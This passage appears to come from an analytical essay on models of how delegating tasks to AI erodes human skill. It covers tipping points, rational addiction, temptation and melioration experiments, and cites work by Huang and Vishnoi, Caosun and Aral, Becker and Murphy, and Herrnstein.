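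The tipping share is one point on a longer boundary, because a learner's current skill need not match the share she delegates. She may, for example, have just left a job where she did everything herself. Huang and Vishnoi prove that the boundary is a single curve through the saddle, rising from no skill and no delegation to full skill and total delegation. Learners who start above the curve end up delegating everything, and those who start below it end up delegating nothing. Each side is a basin of attraction, a set of starting points that lead to the same end. Because the curve rises, a novice can end up delegating everything from a starting share that would be safe for an expert.

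With their default settings (AI skill 0.5, Δ = 2, κ = 3), a small difference in how much a learner delegates at the start can determine whether her skill ends up growing or declining. At a skill of 0.4, the boundary between these outcomes is at about 24% delegation. If she starts at that skill and delegates 20% of her tasks, she delegates a little more at first, but her skill passes the AI's before the habit has grown much, and she then cuts back. If she starts at 30%, her skill also rises at first, to about 0.44. But by then she delegates around 40%, which is too much to sustain that skill, and both her skill and her reasons for working alone decline.

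Someone who is better than the AI can still lose that advantage by delegating. Suppose the AI's skill is 0.8, and an expert with a skill of 0.9 delegates a fifth of her tasks, perhaps because her office expects it. At that rate, she can sustain a skill of only 0.67. She sees that her own work is better and starts to cut back, but she is still delegating about 16% when her skill falls below 0.8. The AI is now better than she is, so she starts delegating more. If she had cut back faster, she would have avoided this. Huang and Vishnoi prove that, in general, reacting faster makes the low-skill basin (the set of starting points that lead to low skill) smaller for people who are better than the AI and larger for people who are worse.

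Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, finds a similar pattern with a different rule for reliance. In his model, a user turns to a tool when it is available and her competence is below a threshold, without comparing the tool's output with her own. Over a range of availability, two users with the same tool can differ, one staying competent and the other dependent. With his parameter values, a user who never learned the skill can no longer learn it once availability exceeds about 0.38 of its maximum, while a well-trained user stays competent until about 0.87. After competence collapses, it does not recover until availability falls far below the level at which the collapse occurred.

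The two-basin pattern also holds under many changes to Huang and Vishnoi's assumptions, though they proved it only for the main version and rely largely on simulations and local analysis for the rest. If learners overestimate the AI, the low-skill basin grows. If they learn something from reading the AI's output, their skill under total delegation rises from zero to βθₐ/(β + Δ), where β is the strength of that learning. This is half the AI's skill when β equals Δ. Random noise in the comparison blurs the boundary between the basins but leaves two typical outcomes.

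None of this is evidence that real people have such a boundary. Huang and Vishnoi explain how to estimate one from records of which tasks people delegate and from occasional tests without AI, but they illustrate the method with invented data. They also describe results that would count against their account, such as finding that the side of the estimated boundary where people start doesn't predict how well they later perform without AI.

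### Short-term gain and long-term loss

In their other main theorem, Huang and Vishnoi compare a learner who delegates some of her tasks to an AI with a twin who has no AI. Both start with the same skill, which is lower than the AI's. The learner who delegates may do better at first, but after some finite time she does worse than her twin and never catches up. The gap shrinks toward zero if she is in the high-skill basin, but if she is in the low-skill basin it settles at (1 − θₐ)², the loss on work the AI does alone.

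The twin's skill grows at the rate θ(1 − θ)², which is positive until she is perfect, so she eventually passes the AI. From then on, her work is better than the learner's, whether the learner delegates to the AI or does the work herself. The twin's work is better than what the learner does herself because the twin has had more practice.

The theorem doesn't cover how long this takes. Solving the twin's equation from a starting skill of 0.4 gives the times below, in arbitrary units.

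| AI skill | Tipping share at the saddle (Δ = 2) | Time until the twin catches up with the AI | Lasting loss at total delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 11% | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 22 | 0.0025 |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 103 | 0.0001 |

If the twin needed three months to match an AI with skill 0.5, she would need about seven years to match one with skill 0.95 and 35 years to match one with skill 0.99. For a very good AI, the long-run loss may come after she has retired.

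More importantly, the proof requires that practice alone eventually makes anyone perfect. Because it assumes the AI's skill is below 1, every learner who keeps practicing eventually outperforms any AI. That is plausible for some tasks, such as summarizing a familiar document, but nobody becomes as reliable at arithmetic as a calculator.

Replacing the learning term with (1 − x)(0.7 − θ) tests how much depends on this, because practice can then raise skill only to 0.7. If the AI's skill is 0.5, there is still a tipping share, now at 17% for Δ = 2, and the twin still ends up ahead. If the AI's skill is 0.8, the twin never catches up, because total delegation leaves a lasting loss of 0.04, compared with the twin's 0.09. The learner still loses her skill, but her work is better than the twin's for as long as she has the AI.

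Krakauer does allow a ceiling below perfection, which in his model depends on the tool's transparency, the fraction of its workings that a user can reconstruct in her head. A map is transparent, unlike satellite navigation. But he tracks the competence left when someone takes the tool away, so we can't tell from his model whether the user was better off with it.

### All or none

Even where Huang and Vishnoi's assumption about practice holds, their main model can't show that partial delegation is better than both total delegation and none. The model keeps the AI's quality constant, and under that condition no mixture beats the better of the two extremes. In this model the better extreme is always no delegation, since it ends in perfect work.

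In one of their variants, the quality of delegated work depends on the user, with an effective skill of wθ + (1 − w)θₐ, where w is the weight on the learner's own skill. With w = 0.5 and an AI skill of 0.8, delegated work begins at 0.8 for a learner who matches the AI and falls to 0.4 once she has lost her skill. The lasting loss rises from 0.04 to 0.36, while the tipping share doesn't change. This much larger loss fits the earlier conclusion that the danger is greatest when the AI's value depends on the user's judgment. But an average of two skills can't exceed the higher one, so a fully practiced person gains nothing from using the AI. In the analyst's case, by contrast, a delegated report is initially worth more than either the AI or the analyst could produce alone, which is why a mixture can be best.

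Di Santi and Florida (2026), in *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, found the same limit by simulation. They gave the AI a fixed reliability, tried three patterns of reliance with various rates of skill loss, and compared the joint output with that of the better of the human and the AI working alone. The joint output was never better, even with no skill loss. It could be better only after they added a term through which the skill that people retained contributed to the assisted output. A mixture is therefore worthwhile only if the retained skill also improves what the person gets from the AI.

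A lasting mixture requires something else, namely that the AI lose its lead as delegation spreads. Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, get this from crowding. In their model each person in a population either works alone or uses AI, and people tend to copy those who do better. AI output becomes less original as more people use similar tools, so its value falls. Leaving aside random switches, the result depends on two comparisons:

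- If AI pays less than unaided work when nobody uses it but more when everybody does, both extremes are stable and history decides between them.
- If AI pays more when nobody uses it but less when everybody does, the population settles at a mixture.

The same comparisons apply to one person's tasks, with x as the share she delegates. The analyst's AI loses its advantage over her as she delegates more, so if the AI is weak, she settles on delegating some tasks and doing the rest herself. In Huang and Vishnoi's case, the AI's advantage grows as the learner forgets, so she moves toward delegating either everything or nothing.

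Frigerio and colleagues also found that working with average skill overstates how stuck a population gets. In the averaged version, people keep working alone until the benefit of AI reaches 0.92, then switch en masse, and they don't return until it falls to 0.33. When each person has her own skill, and skills adapt about as fast as people change habits, their refined theory puts these points at 0.96 and 0.79, which agrees well with the simulations. The people who still work alone stay practiced, so working alone remains attractive for longer as the benefit of AI rises and becomes attractive again sooner as it falls.

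### Adding social pressure

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, use a similar pair of equations for a whole society. Human capability H grows with practice and decays with delegation. The share delegated changes at the rate

x(1 − x)[γ(K − H) + δx̄],

where K is the AI's capability, x̄ is the average share that other people delegate, and γ and δ are the strengths of the two influences. The first term is the familiar comparison of performance. The second is social pressure, and it makes people delegate more even when they are better than the AI, provided that their advantage is less than (δ/γ)x̄. This goes beyond melioration.

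For any K below 1, the equations again have two stable end states with a saddle point between them. Park and colleagues then simulated a population of 100 with random variation and occasional AI failures. Capability stayed above 0.80 when K was below 0.80, but was 0.59 at K = 0.85, 0.16 at K = 0.90 and under 0.05 at K = 0.95. They call this steep fall the enrichment paradox, after an ecological model in which a richer food supply destabilizes a population of predators and prey.

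Park and colleagues call the threshold near 0.85 a hypothesis, and write that their evidence supports the rates at which skill decays, not the existence of a threshold. In their equations, the high-skill state doesn't disappear until K reaches 1. The earlier collapse comes from random variation that pushes people across the boundary, and the value of K at which it happens ranged from about 0.82 to 0.92 as they changed the parameters.

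At K = 0.95, people who delegate everything have almost no skill left, but the AI does their tasks at 0.95 of the human maximum. Losing the skill is a disaster if the AI becomes unavailable or if the skill matters for other reasons. Otherwise, the loss is about 5% of the human maximum.

### Does better AI widen the trap or close it?

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a better AI lowers the boundary everywhere, so more starting points lead to total delegation. For any learner who delegates at all, some level of AI skill below 1 is enough to put her in the low-skill basin, because a more skilled AI stays ahead of her for longer and she practices less in the meantime. Park and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. But a better AI harms the analyst only up to a point, after which further improvement makes total delegation steadily more valuable.

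The disagreement is partly about what to count. A better AI makes the trap easier to fall into but less harmful to people caught in it. In the table above, raising the AI's skill from 0.5 to 0.95 reduces the tipping share from 33% to under 3%, but it also reduces the lasting loss to a hundredth of its former size. Someone already in the low-skill basin benefits from the better AI, but the effect on all learners together depends on how many of them the boundary passes as it falls, a number that neither model includes.

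The rest comes from a limit on how good the AI can get. Huang and Vishnoi's AI is never better than a fully practiced human, so total delegation always does worse than no delegation. The analyst's AI can improve without limit. Park and colleagues impose the limit in their measurements as well as their equations. They estimate K by dividing an AI's benchmark score by that of human experts, and they count any ratio above 1 as 1. On the US medical licensing exam, every model they list from GPT-4 onward is at that cap. An AI twice as good as an expert would get the same K as one that only equals her, though total delegation would be much more valuable with the better AI.

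Huang and Vishnoi also consider a variant in which the AI's skill grows toward 1. They observe that learners who were once safe can end up in the low-skill basin as its boundary moves past them. But the AI's remaining error shrinks exponentially, while an unaided learner's shrinks only in proportion to 1/t, where t is her practice time. If the AI starts at 0.5 and improves at the rate 0.1θₐ(1 − θₐ), a learner who starts at 0.4 and never delegates passes it quickly and leads for a long time, but the AI passes her again when both are at about 0.97 and stays ahead. A person who delegated everything would then produce better work than one who had practiced all her life. With an AI that keeps improving, the theorem about long-term loss describes only the period when the practiced learner leads.

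## Choosers who foresee the loss of skill

An analyst who plans to retire in two years has little reason to maintain her writing skills. If she hands every report to AI and her skills fade, she may know what she is giving up and be right to accept the loss. From the outside, she looks the same as a meliorator who never considered that loss. Heavy delegation followed by a loss of skill is therefore weak evidence of a mistake, and economists have long explained such behavior without assuming one.

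### The full price of a habit

In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) argued that economists can often explain an apparent change of taste by a change in prices. Someone who listens to a lot of good music learns to hear more in it, so she enjoys each hour of listening more. Stigler and Becker call the accumulated effect of past choices consumption capital. Music is a beneficial addiction because listening adds to that capital, and heroin is a harmful one because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. In these terms, writing one's own reports is like listening to music, and delegating them is like using heroin, at least if lost practice lowers the value of later reports.

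A chooser with foresight takes such effects into account. *A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) adds the discounted value of future harm to a good's market price and calls the sum its full price. The added part is what Herrnstein and his colleagues called an internality, but here the person counts it. She may refuse heroin because of the later harm. If she foresees the harm accurately and takes the drug anyway, Stigler and Becker conclude that she is better off than if somebody had stopped her. Herrnstein's addict is better off when somebody takes the drug away, so the two theories disagree about whether removing an option can help the person who uses it.

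People who foresee the consequences of their choices can also have tipping points. Becker and Murphy call a good potentially addictive if consuming more of it now leads a person to consume more later. If this effect is strong enough, there is a level of past use below which the person drifts toward abstinence and above which their use keeps growing. A stressful period, such as a war or a divorce, can permanently push a rational person past that level. A busy season could do the same to a rational analyst who delegates to AI, so even if her history determined how much she delegates, we couldn't infer that she lacked foresight.

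Becker and Murphy acknowledge that their concept of rationality is weak. It requires a consistent plan but allows any discount rate. As that rate rises without limit, the future harm disappears from the full price. They wonder whether someone who ignores the future entirely should count as rational. They also note that people with few years left have good reason to discount heavily, which applies to the analyst close to retirement.

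Part of their evidence that people look ahead is an estimate they cite that cigarette consumption per person in the United States was 34% lower eleven years after the Surgeon General's first report on smoking in 1964. They think this contradicts the view that most smokers were myopic. The decline is evidence against pure melioration, but it doesn't show that smokers gave the harm its full weight, because those who gave it half its proper weight would also have cut down when they learned of it.

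### What a delegated report costs later

Caosun and Aral apply this kind of reasoning to AI. A decision-maker who understands how skill fades chooses the share of work to delegate so as to maximize output over all future years, with later output discounted. If the share delegated is x, output is

(1 − x)S + x(α + βS − γx).

Here α is what the AI contributes regardless of who uses it, β is how much the user's skill S adds to delegated work, and γ is how quickly the AI's contribution falls as harder tasks go to it. Skill changes at the rate

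κ[S̄(1 − x) − S],

where S̄ is the worker's maximum skill. Skill thus moves toward the level that the current share can sustain, and κ sets the speed. At κ = 0.3 per year, half of any gap closes in about 2.3 years.

If we divide the analyst's values by 10, her case has α = k/10, while β, γ and maximum skill all equal 1. With β = 1, a point of skill is worth the same whether she or the AI writes the report, and this makes the problem easy to solve. Suppose she permanently delegates a slightly larger share. On each additional delegated report she immediately gains k − 20x, the AI's lead on the next task. Her skill will eventually be lower by 10 points per unit of extra share, but the loss builds up over years. If she discounts the future at the rate δ, its present weight is 10κ/(δ + κ). This is the part of the full price that a meliorator ignores. She should delegate more until

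k − 20x = 10κ/(δ + κ).

The table illustrates this for k = 15 and κ = 0.3. Caosun and Aral use a discount rate of 0.10 for a worker planning a ten-year career and 0.33 for a manager who expects to stay three years.

| Chooser | Weight of later skill loss | Share delegated | Value on the first day | Lasting value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully patient | 10 | 0.25 | 13.1 | 10.6 |
| Discount rate 0.10 | 7.5 | 0.375 | 14.2 | 10.5 |
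| Discount rate 0.33 | 4.8 | 0.51 | 15.1 | 9.9 |
| Cares only about today | 0 | 0.75 | 15.6 | 8.1 |
| Meliorator who compares averages | Ignored | 1 | 15 | 5 |

A fully patient analyst picks the mix of delegating and doing the work herself that is best in the long run. An analyst with an ordinary discount rate delegates more, losing a little in the long run but gaining a good deal in the first few years.

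Impatience alone doesn't lead to total delegation in this example. Someone who cares only about today makes the same choices as the analyst who looks at the next task, and stops delegating at three quarters.

That conclusion is less secure in the earlier variant where each delegated report is worth 5 + 2S and so loses value only as her judgment declines. Delegating everything then maximizes today's output. Even so, she would have to be extremely impatient to delegate everything. In the same maximization problem, the lasting share she delegates is about 0.43 at a discount rate of 0.10 and 0.69 at 0.33. It reaches 1 only at a rate of 0.9, when a report due in a year matters to her about 40% as much as one due today.

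Foresight can also lead people to practice even when using AI would bring a larger immediate reward. *Adopting AI Technologies without Traps* (2026) models a low-skilled worker who faces some tasks that build her skill and some novel tasks that reward high skill. She values a reward 10% less for each period she has to wait for it. Over a wide range of rewards, her best policy is to do the training tasks without AI, because the skill she gains will bring her larger rewards from novel tasks later.

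### A loss worth accepting

An informed decision-maker can still adopt AI and end up permanently less productive than before. Caosun and Aral call this steady-state loss. When β = 1 and the best share is below 1, she adopts AI if

α > κS̄/(δ + κ),

but her long-run output exceeds what she had without AI only if

α > (2δ + κ)S̄/(δ + κ).

With κ = 0.3, δ = 0.10 and a maximum skill of 1, the thresholds are 0.75 and 1.25. The analyst therefore accepts a lasting loss when k is between 7.5 and 12.5. At k = 10 she delegates an eighth of her reports. Her overall value rises from 10 to 11.1 on the first day, falls below 10 after about seven years, and settles at 9.84. After discounting, the early gains outweigh the later losses, and the whole path is as good to her as a steady 10.16.

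She would accept a loss of at most 1.6% in this example at that discount rate. Caosun and Aral also remark that the long-run shortfall is usually small. A meliorator who compares averages, by contrast, delegates everything at k = 10 and ends up with nothing. Informed choice can easily explain a modest decline below the old level of output, but in the running example it can't explain a collapse.

But it can explain total delegation if the AI handles all the analyst's reports about equally well. Suppose task order lowers the AI value by only 1.5 points instead of 10, so that A(x) = k + S(x) − 1.5x. (This corresponds to the value of γ in Caosun and Aral's map of beneficial and harmful deployments.) At k = 11 and a discount rate of 0.10, delegating even the hardest report brings her an immediate gain of 8 and a later loss of 7.5, so she delegates everything. Her overall value nearly doubles on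 the first day, to 19.5, and stays above 10 for ten years before settling at 9.5.

She could have had a lasting value of 10.17 by delegating a third. Her choices meet the definition of a primrose path, because each was for the currently better option and a meliorator would have made the same ones. But they aren't a mistake, because over her whole future, discounted from the first day, total delegation is worth the same to her as a steady 12, compared with 11 for the mixture and 10 for no AI. The overall value W(x) ranks lasting allocations and leaves out the years it takes to reach them. Someone who expects to do a job for only five more years will spend most of them benefiting from the skill she already has.

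The time it takes to learn can justify total delegation even for a newcomer. In the earlier case, a delegated report is always worth 7 and a fully practiced analyst's own report is worth 10. A newcomer with no skill who starts writing all her reports needs four years, at κ = 0.3, before hers are as good as the AI's. Learning is worthwhile only if her discount rate is below about 0.13, which corresponds to a planning horizon of roughly eight years or more. If her horizon is shorter, she is right to keep delegating every report.

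Caosun and Aral argue that optimal choices can permanently separate novices from experts when AI substitutes for skill (β below 1), but their numerical example doesn't support this. In the example, the maximum skill is 5, and workers below 1.67 delegate everything and lose all their skill. Their usage rule gives that threshold when future skill has no value, so the plotted novices behave as if they care only about today. With the parameters they list, a worker who starts with no skill would get a discounted total of 25 from never using AI and 15 from always using it, so a novice with foresight would practice.

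*The AI Skill Trap* (Cai, 2026) offers a better example of total delegation by workers with foresight. Its workers plan ahead over finite careers, and heavy AI use slows their learning. Below a certain skill level, rebuilding skill would take too long to be worthwhile. The AI learns from a shared record of what workers do, and those who delegate add little new information to it. The workers ignore this effect on others, so they use AI too much.

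Cai then considers a planner who takes all these effects into account. If every new worker starts with the lowest skill, the planner reduces average AI use from 0.88 to 0.39, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (full use). The planner still leaves a group of low-skilled workers fully dependent on AI, because teaching them costs more than it returns. The lifetime welfare gain is 11.8% when Cai compares only the two long-run states, but it falls to 0.3% after counting the output lost while workers relearn. These figures come from a calibrated model, so they are rough at best, but they show how much a comparison of long-run states can overstate the gain from changing course.

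### When somebody else sets the share

All of this assumes that the person who chooses is also the one who loses the skill. Caosun and Aral use the term "augmentation trap" only for deployments that leave a worker worse off over her whole future than if AI had never arrived, judged by her own discount rate and counting any other value she places on the skill. A fully informed worker who decides for herself how much to delegate can't be in this trap, because she could have delegated nothing. A worker can be in it only if someone else decides for her or the decision leaves out something she cares about.

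A manager who will leave in three years sees the gains from AI during her tenure and little of the damage. In one of Caosun and Aral's examples, such a manager sets AI use at 0.26, while a worker with a ten-year horizon would choose 0.14. Under the manager's choice, the worker ends up with 75% of her potential skill instead of 86%. *The Capability Transfer* (2026), which keeps their equations, uses the manager's discount rate as its standard case. That seems right for most employees, though not for a freelancer who decides her own AI use.

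For the analyst at k = 15, such a manager would choose a share of 0.51. Her long-run output would be slightly lower than without AI, which is a steady-state loss, but there would be no trap because the early gains would still leave her better off over her career. The trap appears for k between about 4.8 and 10.2. Even in that range, the manager's short horizon lowers the value of her career by less than 2%, because both of them stop delegating when the reports get hard. If the AI handles all reports about equally well (the 1.5-point case), the reduction can reach an eighth.

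Skill may also be worth something outside the job. A software engineer can take her skill to another employer if she works in a city with many of them, but not if she works in a company town. Suppose the analyst and her firm have the same discount rate, 0.10, and the firm sets its preferred share of 0.375 at k = 15. She is worse off than without AI if each point of skill is worth more than half a point a year to her outside the job. At exactly half a point, she would choose a share of about 0.19. She may also forget to count this outside value when she decides, which makes it an internality again.

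In *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026), a firm decides how much to keep a worker involved so that she can take over when AI fails. She learns both from working with AI output and from handling failures, so her learning is proportional to π(1 − π), where π is the chance that the AI works. At 99% reliability, she learns about a ninth as fast as at 90%, and the firm needs her a tenth as often. Given its own costs and benefits, the firm may then have good reason to let her skill decline.

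A patient firm might do the same. *Automation, Learning, and Career Dynamics* (Afrouzi, Blanco and colleagues, 2026) studies skills that workers can use throughout an industry. A firm that leaves entry-level tasks to junior workers helps train the whole industry's future managers, but it has no reason to count that benefit. If workers can learn a lot on the job, the same technology can lead to an economy with much learning or one with little or none. Firms earn about the same profits in both, so workers bear almost all of the loss when there is less learning. A worker could not prevent this by planning better, because no single worker can accept a wage low enough to change how much a firm automates.

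### Paying to resist temptation

People who foresee the harm from delegation may also delegate too much because they find it hard to turn down an immediate reward. *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026) models this with a junior researcher who foresees everything. In each period she chooses either a short-term project, which yields a reward of 1 immediately if it succeeds, or a long-term project, which yields a larger reward in the next period. The present value of that later reward, G, is greater than 1.

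While unskilled, she succeeds with probability p_N on her own and with a higher probability, p_A, if AI does the project. Working on her own for one period lets her become skilled, after which she always succeeds, but if she uses AI she stays unskilled. Her cost of self-control is a number c (α in the paper) times the square of the difference between the best immediate payoff available and the immediate payoff of the option she chooses.

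If p_N = 0.5, p_A = 0.8 and G = 1.5, an unskilled researcher's best immediate payoff without AI is 0.5, from the short project. The long project is worth 0.75 but makes her forgo that 0.5, so its net value is 0.75 − 0.25c. With AI, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8, and the net value of doing the long project by hand falls to 0.75 − 0.64c, although the project itself is unchanged. In each situation she prefers the short project once c exceeds a cutoff.

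| Situation | Cutoff for c | Value here |
|---|---|---|
| Unskilled, no AI available | (G − 1)/p_N | 1 |
| Unskilled, AI does the project | (G − 1)/p_A | 0.625 |
| Unskilled, AI available but she works by hand | (G − 1)/(2p_A − p_N) | 0.455 |
| Skilled | G − 1 | 0.5 |

Fudenberg and Levine distinguish four effects of AI on an unskilled researcher.

| Effect | What happens when AI becomes available | When it can occur with these numbers |
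|---|---|---|
| Blowing off | She has AI do the long project and doesn't learn | c below 0.625, impatient |
| Discouragement | She gives up the long project and has AI do the short one | c from 0.625 to 1, impatient |
| Reversal | She switches to the short project but does it by hand | c from 0.455 to 1, patient |
| Encouragement | She becomes skilled, which she would not have done without AI | Never (requires G above 3) |

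Suppose a researcher has c = 0.8. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.55 to her and the short one 0.5, so she does the long project and becomes skilled. With AI available, the long project by hand falls to 0.24 and the short one by hand to 0.43, while using AI on the short project gives her 0.8. Her choice then depends on her discount factor, the weight she gives to the next period relative to the current one. If it is below 0.65, she uses AI and never learns. If it is above 0.65, she works by hand to become skilled, but she now picks the short project, even though she never uses the AI.

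Her choice reverses only if self-control gets disproportionately harder as the forgone reward grows. In the example, AI adds 0.07 to the self-control she needs to do the short project by hand and 0.31 to what she needs for the long one. If the self-control she needs were proportional to the reward she forgoes, AI would add the same amount for both projects and her choice between them would not change.

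She can also be worse off with AI than without it, even though she makes every decision herself. With a discount factor of 0.6, she uses AI and averages 0.8 per period, but she would have averaged 0.82 if AI had never existed. At 0.9 she doesn't use it, but its availability still lowers her average from 0.955 to 0.943. Stigler and Becker rejected this conclusion for heroin. A person who foresees everything can benefit from losing an option if turning it down is itself a burden.

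Encouragement is the strangest of the four. Let G = 4 and c = 3.7, with the same success rates. Without AI, our researcher prefers to stay unskilled, because the long project is then worth 1.075 to her. If she became skilled, she could earn a certain 1 at any moment, and turning that down would lower her payoff so much that she could do no better than 1. With AI, she faces more temptation in the unskilled state too, and her best option there falls to 0.83. If her discount factor is above about 0.8, she now decides to become skilled, but she is worse off than she was without AI. At a discount factor of 0.9, her average payoff falls from 1.075 to 0.92.

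It's hard to picture an analyst who stays bad at her job to protect herself from temptation, and encouragement occurs only when the delayed reward is large and self-control is very difficult. The more important assumption is that a skilled person always does better without AI. Fudenberg and Levine keep this assumption in their more general version. Their model is therefore a better fit for a student who needs to learn the basics than for an experienced analyst whose judgment makes AI valuable.

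### Telling the explanations apart

The analyst may delegate heavily because she doesn't know how it affects her skill, because she cares little about later years, because she finds AI hard to resist, or because her manager has set the share of work she delegates. A record of how much she delegates can't distinguish these cases, but changing her circumstances and observing how she responds could.

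| Reason for heavy delegation | If she learns how much skill she will lose | If she can block her own access to AI | If she gains control over the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Delegates less | Sees no need, until she learns of the loss | No change |
| Impatience | No change | Declines | No change |
| Temptation | No change | Accepts and may pay for it | No change |
| Manager's decision | No change while the manager decides | Would not need to | Delegates less |

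Information won't change much for a meliorator who already knows about the internality but underweighs it, so she can look like someone who is impatient. To tell the two apart, one could show her a list of possible shares of work to delegate over the coming year, with the results of each, and have her commit to one. An impatient person should pick roughly the share she already delegates, while a meliorator should pick a smaller one because the list makes her compare allocations. Someone who struggles with temptation might also pick a smaller share, so this test works best alongside the offer to block access.

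Becker and Murphy proposed a different test of foresight. If people plan ahead, they should use less of an addictive good today when they expect its price to rise. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* finds that earlier results from this test are fragile, and instead uses cigarette taxes that American states have enacted but not yet put into effect. It finds that smokers cut down after these taxes are announced.

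The same test could mislead if applied to AI. In Caosun and Aral's model, a point of skill adds 1 + (β − 1)x to a year's output, where x is the share delegated that year. A future price rise would reduce x. If β = 1, as for the analyst, this leaves the value of skill unchanged, so a person with perfect foresight wouldn't react before the price went up. If β is above 1, she should delegate *more* in the meantime, since her skill will be worth less once she uses less AI. Announcing a well-paid test without AI in six months would reveal foresight more clearly, because it raises the value of skill whatever β is. Someone who plans ahead would start to practice, and practice more as the date approached, while a pure meliorator wouldn't.

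Researchers could test for temptation in AI use by copying a study of social media. *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) separates inattention to habit formation, which should weaken people's response to a known future price, from self-control problems, which should make them want limits on themselves. According to The Hamilton Project, an economic policy group, 89% of participants who received a tool for limiting their own screen time used it, though they were neither required nor paid to. They were also willing to pay to keep it. An impatient person with no self-control problem would have no use for such a tool. If people who rarely use AI at work would also pay to block it, that would support Fudenberg and Levine's more unusual claim that an option can make people worse off even when they don't use it.

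Caosun and Aral suggest testing for a manager's influence by randomly assigning managers to bonuses based on either short-term output or several years of performance. If managers' short horizons cause the loss of skill, workers whose managers get short-term bonuses should use more AI and lose more skill. The difference should appear only where the long-run harm from AI is close to its benefit, so finding none in a job where AI clearly helps wouldn't be evidence against this explanation. An easier test is to compare an analyst's work for her employer with work she does for herself. If she still writes her own newsletter by hand but delegates every report at the office, neither ignorance nor temptation is a good explanation for the delegation.

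## Do people choose by current returns?

To tell a meliorator from a maximizer, an experimenter has to make each choice change the value of later choices. Psychologists first did this with rats and pigeons. Herrnstein and colleagues reviewed about half a dozen such experiments, in which the animals typically missed between a quarter and a third of the rewards they could have had, roughly as melioration predicts. The experiments on people used coins and buttons instead of AI, but some had a structure close to the analyst's problem.

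### Two keys

Herrnstein, Prelec and Vaughan ran the earliest of the human experiments in 1986. Each of their 17 subjects sat in front of two keys and a light. Pressing either key while the light was on earned two cents, and then the subject had to wait for the light to come back on. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the subject had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. The subjects made 100 practice choices and then had ten minutes to earn money. The experimenters advised them to make as many choices as possible, but didn't explain what determined the waits.

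The best policy was to press only key 2, except perhaps in the last few choices. A pure meliorator would press only key 1 and earn 67% of the maximum. No subject maximized. All but one pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and more than 40% pressed key 1 at least nine times out of ten.

Herrnstein and colleagues later used the same arrangement with waits of 2 + 4r seconds for the faster key and 4 + 4r seconds for the slower one, where r is the share of the last ten choices that went to the faster key. Each press of the faster key saves two seconds immediately but raises r by 0.1 for the next ten choices, which adds 0.4 seconds to each wait, or four seconds in total. Someone who always presses the faster key ends up waiting six seconds each time, compared with four for someone who always presses the slower one.

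This is hard to discover by trying the slower key once or twice. A subject who switches after using only the faster key waits 8 seconds instead of 6, then 7.6, then 7.2. Her waits don't drop below 6 seconds until the seventh. An analyst who has been delegating all her reports and then writes a few herself would have the same experience.

If the faster key stands for delegation, total delegation is the worst allocation in this experiment and no delegation is the best. The average wait is 4 + 2r seconds, so every mixture falls between the two. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people can end up at the wrong extreme, but it doesn't test whether they would miss a good mixture, which the analyst with k = 15 needs to find.

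### Measuring the weight on later effects

In their 1993 experiments, Herrnstein and colleagues paid volunteers at Harvard and the University of Chicago to operate a "money machine" on a computer screen. The subjects dropped coins from a left or right hopper, and their recent choices affected either the coins' value or how fast they fell. The researchers wanted to know what determines μ, the weight a person gives to later effects, which is 0 for melioration and 1 for maximization.

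They calculated the allocations that a pure meliorator and a maximizer would reach, and measured how close each subject came to each allocation. They didn't estimate μ itself. Their melioration index is 1 for a subject at the meliorator's allocation and falls to 0 at the maximizer's. Their maximization index is 1 at the maximizer's allocation and falls to 0 at the meliorator's.

We can convert the results of some of the experiments into values of μ. The first experiment was a loose model of overwork, with 64 subjects and two keys that stood for work and time at home. The coins from both keys lost value when a subject chose work more often. A meliorator would choose home 20% of the time and a maximizer 86%. On average, subjects chose home about 75% of the time when payoffs depended on their last six choices, and about 65% when payoffs depended on their last 20. Given the experiment's payoff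 curves, those averages correspond to a μ of about 0.6 and 0.4, respectively. Someone who consistently chose home at those rates would earn about 96% and 88% of the maximum, while a pure meliorator would earn less than half.

These values of μ may be misleading, because a subject who pressed keys at random would choose home half the time and appear to have a μ of 0.24. Herrnstein and colleagues suspected that some subjects with the longer history were choosing more or less at random.

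No such conversion is possible for the two-key arrangement, where pressing the faster key gains a person two seconds now and loses her four later. She should always press it if her μ is below 0.5 and never if it is above 0.5. If she presses it 40% of the time, we therefore can't infer a μ of 0.6 or any other fixed value. She is probably unsure or still experimenting. To measure her μ, an experimenter would have to vary the later loss and see when she switches. Someone with a μ of 0.25, for example, would give up the faster key only when the later loss was more than four times the immediate gain.

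### What makes people meliorate

Several of the 1993 experiments used the two-key arrangement or a version of it in which the coins differed in value instead of speed. In all of these, choosing the currently better option led to a later loss twice as large as the immediate gain, so always choosing it was the worst possible policy.

| Condition | Share of late choices that went to the currently better option |
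|---|---|
| Options differ in speed, last 10 choices count | 78% |
| Options differ in amount, last 10 choices count | 31% |
| Speed, last 10 choices count (new subjects) | 85% |
| Speed, last 3 choices count | 46% |
| Speed, no hint | 86% |
| Speed, vague hint | 73% |
| Speed, explicit hint | 40% |

The length of the history that affected payoffs made a large difference. With a history of three choices, pressing the faster key adds about 1.3 seconds to each of the next three waits. With a history of ten, it adds 0.4 seconds to each of the next ten. The total delay is four seconds either way, but it is harder to notice when spread over more choices. Herrnstein and colleagues calculated that the three-choice history covered about 15 seconds and the ten-choice history about 50. A history of less than a minute was enough to bring most subjects close to the worst allocation.

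Subjects did much better when the coins differed in value. The trade-off was proportionally the same, since the currently better coin was worth 0.3 cents more and choosing it took 0.6 cents off later coins. But the screen showed a coin's value as a number, whereas subjects had to judge a wait for themselves.

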